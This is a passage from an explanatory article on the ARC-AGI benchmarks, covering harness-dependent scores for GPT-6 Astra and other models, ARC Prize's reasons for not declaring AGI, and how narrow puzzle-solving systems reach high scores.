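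The fair comparison is between those two figures. The official 7.8% came from the semi-private games, so it differs from the 38.3% in both harness and games. The Decoder reported the result as a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Opus 5, but that comparison has the same problem, because Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on the semi-private games in the official harness.

It isn't clear which set is easier. The paper calls the hidden games significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's claim.

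ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. According to The Decoder, Chollet distinguished between general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers and harnesses made for the benchmark. However, ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. If so, the harness that was meant to be neutral put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

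Chollet's distinction fits the rules in ARC Prize's paper quite well. Those rules exclude systems prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3 and allow models behind a general-purpose interface. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no strategy for the games, and OpenAI already used them in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The paper also predicted that AI companies would build the most general ideas from harness research into their products. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

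The Duke harness is harder to classify because its tool for searching past moves could be useful far beyond these games, but its builders developed it on ARC-AGI-3.

### Astra in both harnesses

When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it used both harnesses and announced it would report both from then on. It also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before replying. The table gives the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

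| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

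The two headline scores are the best in each harness, and they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points, slightly less than the 37.2 points between the headline scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Remembering earlier moves evidently helped Astra more than extra thinking on each move.

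The score in the bottom row rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though a model at that setting may do little or no private reasoning for the harness to preserve. The better handling of the game's history may therefore explain much of the gain, at least at that setting, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

Small differences in the table probably mean nothing, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score and does not average. Chance could easily account for the difference between 98.4% and 99.9%. (The same policy sets a limit of $10,000 a run, which all twelve of these runs exceeded.)

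Every run in the Provider Adapter cost less than its counterpart in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, maximum effort was the cheapest setting, perhaps because the model wastes more moves when it thinks less, and each move costs money. The best Standard run cost about $475 a game, and the best Provider Adapter run cost about $340. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

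The comparison of actions was much more favourable to the model. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize called this "a material milestone" but did not claim that the model is AGI. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI systems to solve games but still need far more exploration than people. It found instead that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

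These figures apply only to the Provider Adapter, although the summary at the top of ARC Prize's post gives the 96% without naming a harness. The scoring also gives little extra credit for doing better than people. A system that needs half as many moves as people scores no higher on a level than one that needs 13% fewer. Levels finished in very few moves can make up for levels that took many, so Astra could score 99.9% without beating the baseline on 99.9% of levels.

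### Later results

A comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread in September, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web acknowledged that its own launch coverage had made the comparison without mentioning this. In the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, which is still large. Some coverage distinguished Astra's two scores from the first day, including Buntz (2026), whose headline was *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

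ARC Prize's own summary, *Results*, can cause the same confusion because it lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without giving the harness. It runs to 20 November 2026. A news report by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, covers results that ARC Prize released on 4 December and separates the scores by harness for some of the newest models. The table below combines these sources.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
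|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (inferred) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The July scores come from the official harness of the time. ARC Prize's list gives 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 without naming a harness. However, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* recognises only two harnesses, and Faisal gives 81.2% for the Standard one, which suggests that the 97.7% came from the other. This reasoning doesn't work for a model with only one published score. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, has 72.4% in the list, and without knowing the harness nobody can tell whether it did better or worse than Astra.

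The company that appears to lead depends on the harness. The Provider Adapter column is now saturated, with GPT-6.2 Astra the first model to reach 100% and all four scores within three points of each other. The Standard harness still separates the models clearly and ranks them differently, with Claude Fable 5.2 about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Should the model have to pass on its own?

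ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. All the information needed to solve each game is available there, and the model only has to decide what to write down. Astra did this well, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the controls and its unfinished plans. A person who knew she would forget her thoughts after every move would also take careful notes, and it seems reasonable to expect the same of a general system. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that this requirement is demanding but not unreasonable.

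However, the comparison with people is weaker than ARC Prize makes it sound, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the Standard harness takes that memory away from a model. The paper likens the official test to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no tools. The testers did work without a notepad or code interpreter, but they kept their memory. A low score under the Standard harness can therefore mean that the model learned slowly, or that it learned something and then lost it.

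OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings as its customers, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The company has an obvious interest in this, since using those settings raises its scores and promotes its newer interface. But the evidence no longer comes only from OpenAI, because ARC Prize reproduced a large gain with Astra on games that the public has never seen. The Provider Adapter result seems more relevant to whether an AI system can learn these games as efficiently as a person, because the system can then use its earlier reasoning, as a person can.

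It is less suitable for ranking models from different companies. Each company's features work differently, so a lead could come mostly from a better method of summarising old moves rather than from a better model. ARC Prize also cannot read the preserved reasoning, whereas anyone can read the notes a model writes in the Standard harness. If a company ever tuned its memory features to games like these, outsiders would have trouble noticing. The Standard harness makes such tuning harder, but it can still suit one company's models better than another's, as the July dispute showed, even though every model gets the same set-up.

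## What does ARC Prize claim when a model passes its test?

When a model does well on an ARC-AGI test, ARC Prize vouches for the score and says what kind of progress it thinks the score shows. It did not call OpenAI's o3 AGI in 2024 or GPT-6 Astra AGI in 2026. Chollet mainly cited what o3 still got wrong as the reason in 2024, whereas the foundation cited the limits of its own test in 2026.

### o3 and the first test

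OpenAI's o3 was an early reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that it scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 when it generated six samples (separate tries at a solution) per task. With 1,024 samples per task, it scored 87.5% and used about 172 times as much computing. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had scored 5% in 2024.

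Chollet called this a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles. Both scores were above the 64.2% that the foundation later listed for the average person on ARC-AGI-1, and the higher score was also above 85%, the target in ARC Prize's competition. At the prices ARC Prize now uses for its estimate, o3 cost about $27 a task in the cheaper set-up and $4,560 in the other, while a person cost about $5.

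But Chollet also wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet". One reason was that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, which he took as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. Even with the heavier computing, o3 failed about 9% of the 400 public evaluation tasks, and he described the ones it failed as straightforward for people. His post shows three of them but gives no human success rates. Since the average person fails more than a third of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, it would help to know whether people really do well on the ones o3 missed.

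His other reason was that early tests suggested o3 might score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The forecast about o3 held up, since ARC Prize estimated that an early version scored only 4% when the new test came out. The forecast about people is harder to check, because the average tester scored 60% and nobody reported a separate figure for smart people.

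Chollet also had two doubts about o3's method that a higher score would not have resolved, though he admitted that he was speculating about how the model worked. He thought that earlier language models mostly retrieved small procedures they had stored in training, while o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning for one that fitted the task. A chain of reasoning in ordinary language can't be run on the example grids to check its output, as a computer program can, so another model has to judge it. He also thought that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned board games by playing against itself.

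The 87.5% score also needs some care because OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the same system.

### ARC-AGI-2 goes from 3% to 95%

In May 2025, the best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December the best verified commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. A system that the team Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 a task. On its results page for *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation wrote that "AGI remains unsolved" and that new ideas were still needed.

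Scores then rose quickly. The table shows some of the leading results on both tests. The 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's list of results.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% or 87.5% | – |
| May 2025 | Best models | – | about 3% |
| December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
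| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading systems. Ten of the listed models score 98.5%, including Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. On ARC-AGI-2, the leaders still differ by a few points, but all of them score far above the average human tester.

By the summer of 2026, Chollet's second argument against o3 no longer applied, because leading models were doing well on the test he had expected to expose o3's weakness. ARC-AGI-3 was the only test in the series that still showed a large gap between AI and people, and Astra closed that gap in September, at least in one harness.

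### "We are not claiming that it is AGI"

ARC Prize called Astra's results "a major milestone worth celebrating" and a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. It also said that Astra had met the standard the test had set.

The foundation gave three grounds for not claiming that Astra is AGI:

- It had made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI".
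- The test has a tightly bounded scope and format.
- The games are *deterministic*, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and they have closed-ended mechanics and goals. The real world is more complex and open-ended.

The first ground helps answer the suspicion that ARC Prize changed its rule after seeing the score, but it isn't evidence about Astra. The other two concern how far the result applies outside the test. The owner of a small shop may set the same price on two Saturdays and sell twice as much on one of them, and she has no final level to complete. Astra's result is little evidence of how it would cope with these conditions.

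None of the three grounds is a task that Astra fails, which is a large change from 2024, when Chollet could point to specific puzzles that o3 failed. This explains why the statement "We are not claiming that it is AGI" leaves the question open, whereas Chollet had given his personal opinion that o3 was not AGI.

ARC Prize could have made a stronger case by citing its belief that a future AGI should pass in the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. If AGI requires passing in that harness, Astra did not qualify. The foundation didn't list this among its grounds, perhaps because it was using the two harnesses to answer different questions.

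### What a pass is worth

These verdicts rest on the idea of a *residual gap*, ARC Prize's name for what people can still learn easily and AI cannot. Its tests are meant to find and measure that gap. If a system fails a fair test that ordinary people pass, there is a gap, but passing shows only that this particular gap has closed, and there may be others. Similarly, being unable to order a coffee in Paris would disprove someone's claim to speak fluent French, but ordering one successfully wouldn't show that she could follow a French film.

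Chollet wrote in his post on o3 that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI."

Some invented numbers show how uneven the evidence from a single test can be. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new system is AGI before we test it. An AGI would pass the test 95% of the time, and a system that isn't AGI would pass 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be AGI and 900 would not. Of the 100, 95 would pass and 5 would fail. Of the 900, 450 would pass and 450 would fail. So:

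> chance of AGI after a pass = 95 ÷ (95 + 450) ≈ 17%
>
> chance of AGI after a fail = 5 ÷ (5 + 450) ≈ 1%

A pass raises the probability modestly, from 10% to about 17%, while a fail lowers it to about 1%.

How much a pass raises the probability that a system is AGI depends heavily on the assumption that 50% of systems that aren't AGI could pass. If only 5% of them could, a pass would raise the probability to about 68%, but if 90% could, it would raise it only to about 10.5%. People who disagree about what Astra's score means may therefore be disagreeing about how easily a system without general intelligence could get it. For example, intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, argued that a model and harness that together saturate ARC-AGI-3 must be "effectively AGI", which follows only if hardly any systems short of AGI could do the same.

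Passing several tests is better evidence than passing one, but the gain is smaller when the tests overlap, as the three versions of ARC-AGI do. Chollet created the first and co-founded the organisation that made the other two, all three presuppose much the same core knowledge, and a model that can pass the third will usually pass the first two as well, whether or not it is AGI. Three independent passes, each with the odds in the first example, would raise the probability that Astra is AGI from 10% to about 43%, so its actual passes on the three versions should raise it by less.

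A fail is strong evidence against AGI only if an AGI would almost always pass, and a bad harness can make that false. Suppose the software around the model discards information it needs, so that an AGI passes only 60% of the time and other systems pass 30%. Of the 1,000 systems, 40 AGIs and 630 others would then fail. A fail would lower the probability of AGI only from 10% to about 6% (40 ÷ 670), whereas with a good harness it would have been nearly decisive. The probability after a pass would hardly change, at about 18%.

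This happened to some extent in the July 2026 dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* interpreted Chollet's response as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't come close to passing even with better settings, so the verdict on that model stands, but ARC Prize's own software caused part of the gap it had reported. Using Astra's 62.7% to rule it out as an AGI has the same problem, because it assumes that an AGI would still do well without its earlier reasoning.

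### Certified scores and the 85% prize

ARC Prize certifies that a given model got a given score under stated conditions. Its *Leaderboard* has a verified section for results that the foundation has checked, and a separate community section. A verified score does not certify that a model is AGI. The community scores come from the developers themselves, and the foundation warns against reading them as evidence of progress towards AGI, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

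The 85% mark is a target in ARC Prize's competitions, which run on the data-science platform Kaggle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) requires entrants to reach 85% on the private tasks within Kaggle's limits on computing, and winners must make their solutions open source. o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but met none of the other conditions. It was tested on semi-private tasks, cost thousands of dollars a task to run, and was a closed commercial model. The leading commercial models had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by June 2026, but for the same reasons they won no prize.

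*ARC Prize 2025* reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 competition, and that the best scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 a task. A year later, four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, having entered with the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Vienna. The team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

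Under ARC Prize's rules, the 2026 Grand Prize would go to the top score, whatever it was, because that year's competition was the last to use ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports instead that the score of 85% unlocked the prize. Passing 85% did earn the four teams a share of a $150,000 bonus pool.

The contest is strong evidence that systems can cheaply solve puzzles of this kind that had not been exposed to outside models. It's weak evidence of AGI, because the entrants built their systems for the contest. If four teams could do this in a year under tight limits on computing, a system probably doesn't need general intelligence to pass ARC-AGI-2. The 50% in the earlier example may therefore be too low for ARC-AGI-2.

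Nobody has yet won the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3. The best entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.4 percentage points behind.

### ARC Prize and the companies it tests

ARC Prize depends on AI companies for access to their newest models, and the companies use its scores to promote those models. By the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI results in the documents they publish with new models.

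Its relationship with OpenAI has been especially visible. The foundation presented o3's scores at an OpenAI event with Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mark Chen, the senior vice-president for research. OpenAI chose the two levels of computing at which ARC Prize tested the model. ARC Prize also said it looked forward to designing its next benchmarks with OpenAI and others.

In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* carried a statement by Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation. He called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" and said that it was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The words "on the benchmark" limit the claim to the test. But he also said that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, without mentioning that this was true only in the Provider Adapter harness. Readers of OpenAI's page therefore got a more favourable picture than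 readers of ARC Prize's post.

There is also evidence that ARC Prize acts independently. It published the 62.7% on launch day beside the 99.9%, and it had published the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol despite what Chollet described as a lot of discussion with OpenAI about how to test the model. It also refused to call Astra AGI, which didn't help a company whose president was saying that he believed AGI had arrived. The foundation has an incentive to be strict, too. It has taken public donations since ARC Prize's *Blog* announced them in February 2025, and it describes its mission as being a "North Star towards AGI", so it will have less to do once people agree that AGI is here. These incentives don't show that any particular score is wrong, and the verdict on Astra can be judged on the reasons given for it.

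### Do the goalposts move?

Each time models have passed one ARC-AGI test, a harder one has been ready or on the way. Critics could therefore complain that ARC Prize keeps moving the goalposts, and that under its rule no system might ever count as AGI. Alberto raised a version of this worry in July 2026, before Astra. He wondered whether the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 would become a historical footnote once models had better memory, and asked what would then happen to ARC-AGI-4, which was already in preparation.

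In December 2024, a combination of many low-cost Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, just short of the 85% needed for the prize. ARC Prize then kept the 85% threshold but switched the competition to ARC-AGI-2, where the best entry of the following year scored 24%. Anyone who had treated 85% on ARC-AGI-1 as the goal could reasonably feel that it had moved.

ARC Prize replies that its benchmarks are meant to "evolve in tandem with frontier AI", as advances in AI raise new research questions that lead to new tests. Chollet had made a similar point about o3, saying that ARC-AGI was a research tool for directing attention to unsolved problems, not an "acid test" for AGI.

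The dates support this reply fairly well. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, long before o3, and ARC Prize had already started on a third test when it published o3's scores. ARC Prize had also said that passing would not count as AGI, so the newer tests did not move the goalposts for AGI.

The complaint that nobody could ever satisfy the rule is harder to answer. Chollet's end point is when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Failed attempts can't prove that it is impossible, because the next designer might succeed. Chollet also didn't say how many people must find a task easy, or how long anyone must search before giving up.

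Still, failed attempts to build such a test can be good evidence that no gap remains, even if they can't prove it. Suppose we are 90% sure that a gap remains, and that a capable team of designers would find it half the time. If five teams search independently and all fail, the probability that a gap remains drops to about 22%. The rule would then work much like other scientific claims that something doesn't exist. But designers would have to report their failed searches as well as their successful ones, and someone would have to specify in advance how much searching is enough. ARC Prize's statements about o3 and Astra don't meet these requirements.

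Each test has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and no model scored above 85% until o3 five years later. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months, if the Provider Adapter counts. This could mean that the gap is shrinking, or that companies are getting better at closing whichever gap ARC Prize has just identified. Chollet's rule depends on whether designers can still find new gaps, and they did find one for ARC-AGI-3, even if the test lasted only five months.

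### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027 and to aim it at what it calls the *invention gap*, according to Faisal. The tasks are supposed to require new ideas, whereas a model could pass the earlier tests by applying known ones. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) similarly describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. In its post on Astra, ARC Prize had already said it was exploring how to evaluate this, along with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

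According to Faisal, the foundation believes 2026 showed that leading AI systems can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Its examples are two reported mathematical proofs, one by OpenAI about the equations of fluid flow and one of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude. It thinks the proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning and exploration. The remaining challenge may be the earlier step of coming up with the idea or deciding what the problem is.

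A test of that step would answer one of the objections to calling Astra AGI, since invention has no fixed goal. But it will be hard to reconcile with the rule that tasks should be easy for ordinary people, most of whom have never proved a theorem or improved an AI system. People do invent small things, such as a new game for a bored child or a way to carry shopping home when the bag breaks, and a test built from problems like these could still follow the rule. It would also be hard to score, because there is no single right answer.

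If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that only a few gifted people could have, a low score will no longer show, as it did on the earlier tests, that AI lacks something ordinary people find easy. A system could fail the test while doing as well as almost everyone. A low score could still matter under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire.

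## Can a system score highly without being general?

A system can score highly on at least ARC-AGI-1 without being general. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, describes a model that solves about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, compared with about 64% for the average person. It has 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while large language models have billions or trillions. Cognizant trained the model from scratch on ARC data, so it has never learned English and can't do everyday tasks such as adding up a bill.

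Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, such as a test score, from *competence*, the underlying ability being tested. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) complain that most AI studies report accuracy and assume it is a good proxy for competence. Their complaint is about construct validity, since a score supports a claim about an ability only if testers can rule out other ways of getting that score. A high ARC-AGI score could come from a system that does nothing but solve these puzzles, from familiarity with the format, or from rules that happen to produce the right grids. Even a system that solves the puzzles as people do may lack abilities that the puzzles never require.

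### Small models that only solve puzzles

Several research teams have built systems like Cognizant's, partly to find out how little a system needs in order to solve these puzzles.

| System | Parameters | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | Trains a new network on each puzzle | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | Repeatedly revises its own answer | 45% | 8% |
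| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | Repeatedly revises its own answer | 32% | 2% |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | Transformer designed around grids | 76% | 17% |
| NVARC, 2025 competition winner | 4 billion | Language model with test-time training | – | 24% |
| AlexNot | None | Searches for short programs | – | 13% |

The scores for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and NVARC come from hidden tasks. Some of the other scores come from public tasks, which can give higher results.

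HRM attracted the most attention. Guan Wang and colleagues published it in June 2025, claiming 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only 1,000 tasks, and presented its design as inspired by the brain. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes a retest on semi-private tasks, followed by an *ablation*, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. HRM scored 32% in the retest, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. Its brain-inspired hierarchy made little difference compared with a similarly sized transformer, the standard design for language models. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop in which the model repeatedly improves its answer. ARC Prize also found that training on one task did little to help HRM with others. It did well mainly by training on examples from the tasks in the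 evaluation.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, builds on HRM. It keeps a draft answer and internal working values, updates the values several times, then revises the draft, for up to 16 rounds. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM relies on an identity code for each puzzle. When researchers replaced the right code with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. TRM therefore can't look at an unfamiliar puzzle and solve it, as a person can. The paper also reports that voting over 1,000 samples added 10.75 percentage points to TRM's score, and that TRM reached most of its final accuracy after the first round of revision.

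TRM also did badly on simpler puzzles in the same format. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new ARC-style tasks, each about a basic concept such as "inside and outside". They trained TRM from scratch on generated data, and it got 7.4% of the test grids right. Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose language model that anyone can download, got 63.5%. TRM was trained differently for ARC-AGI-1, where it scored 45%, so its two scores are only loosely comparable, but the lower one gives little reason to think that TRM has a broad grasp even of coloured grids.

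Case and Danger wrote AlexNot without a neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. Each task takes about 30 seconds of ordinary computing and costs $0.000035. They also adapted it to rediscover equations from scientific and business data, so a method can be more general than the system being tested.

These small systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 at first, but Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks despite its name. Yi-Chia Chen's system won with 91.25%, but it used open-source AI that may already have had broad abilities, so its result doesn't show that a narrow system can pass ARC-AGI-2.

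### Training on each new puzzle

*ARC Prize 2025* credits the top competition scores of both 2024 and 2025 to *test-time training*, in which a system goes on learning during the test. For a puzzle with three examples, it works roughly like this:

1. Before the competition, the team trains a model on public ARC puzzles and often on artificial ones too.
2. When a new puzzle arrives, the system turns its examples into practice problems. It hides the output of one example and uses the other two as clues, which it can do in three ways. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each problem, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more.
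3. The system trains briefly on these problems, changing the model's parameters to suit this one puzzle.
4. It answers the real test grid in several orientations, turns the answers back the right way up and chooses the one that it gets most often.
5. It discards the changes and starts again with the next puzzle.

The gain from test-time training can be hard to measure because teams combine it with other techniques. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes an entry built on NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model. Test-time training alone raised its correct answers from 2 to 3 out of 18 on public evaluation tasks, and from 2 to 6 on 30 artificial tasks. Both samples are small, and only the second gain looks clearly better than chance.

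Test-time training could count in the system's favour. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that its success supports the idea of ARC as a test of how well systems adapt to each task, and adapting to something new is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. But the practice problems are useful only because engineers supplied the knowledge that a rotated or recoloured ARC puzzle usually follows the same kind of rule. This knowledge doesn't carry over to most other work. Rotating an invoice, for example, doesn't give a trainee bookkeeper a new practice problem. In Chollet's terms, the system starts with strong priors about grids, and the percentage score doesn't adjust for them.

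### Guess, check and revise

The other successful technique is the *refinement loop*, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and uses the errors to improve it. Poetiq's system refines computer programs this way, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains.

In the earlier puzzle, where the largest shape turns red, a language model might first write a program that turns the lowest shape red. The system runs the program on the examples, and the output matches the first but not the second. The model then writes another program, perhaps one that colours the longest shape, which fails on the third example. This repeats until a program reproduces all the examples, and the system runs that program on the test grid. Poetiq also combines several independent runs, in case one of them produces a rule that fits the examples but is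 wrong.

This raised the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. Other researchers used an evolutionary version, in which the system generates many candidates and refines the best ones. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists two such systems. Jeremy Berman's system writes its candidate rules in English and scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Eric Pang's writes them in Python, saves useful code for later puzzles, and scored 77.1% and 26.0%.

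These systems rely on general-purpose language models, so they aren't narrow in the way TRM is. But they exploit the solved examples that come with every ARC puzzle, which let a program check itself. ARC Prize wrote in 2025 that AI could reliably automate a task if the model's training covered the subject and the task offered verifiable feedback. Many tasks don't offer such feedback. A manager choosing between two job applicants, for example, can't check her choice against solved examples. When someone objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC-AGI, the company replied that its puzzle solver was specialised but that the broader system behind it was for general use.

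### Learning the format

ARC Prize sends each grid to a language model as rows of digits, with a prompt that doesn't mention ARC or the colours the digits represent. Even so, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Nothing about a grid of digits suggests that 3 is green, so the model had almost certainly learned the colour code from ARC material in its training data.

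ARC Prize takes the model's knowledge that 3 means green as a sign that ARC data is well represented in the model. That knowledge doesn't solve a puzzle, and it isn't evidence that the model had seen the hidden tasks. The foundation thinks familiarity with ARC data helps models with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but it doesn't know how much, or whether companies are training for the tests on purpose.

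Hidden tasks stop a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar tasks. In the same way, a student who has worked through hundreds of past papers may do well in an exam without having seen its questions, because she knows what the examiners like to ask. Such training helps most when the public and hidden tasks are alike, and in ARC-AGI-2 they are similar in difficulty. Vakde writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set also appears in the training set. If so, a system that has learned those concepts only has to recognise and recombine them, which is a narrower ability than learning a new concept from three examples.

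Training on more practice puzzles doesn't always raise a system's score. NVARC won in 2025 with heavy use of artificial puzzles, but *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that training on nearly 96,000 of them gave a score about three points lower than its better model had averaged. The quality of the practice puzzles evidently matters.

The new mechanics in ARC-AGI-3's hidden games should make this kind of practice less useful, but a model can still learn what such games tend to be like. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's 30.2% score to stronger logical reasoning. The article also points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it was trained on the actual tasks.

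Results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give some support to the suspicion. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data from the genre, but acknowledges that Witness can't show what training data Anthropic used. Two games are a small sample, and a model can get better at reasoning and at a particular genre at the same time.

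### Right grid, wrong rule

ARC-AGI scores the grid, so a system gets full credit for a correct answer however it arrived there. Beger and colleagues, a group that includes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, wanted to know which rules the models were using. (The study is also known by the title *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*)

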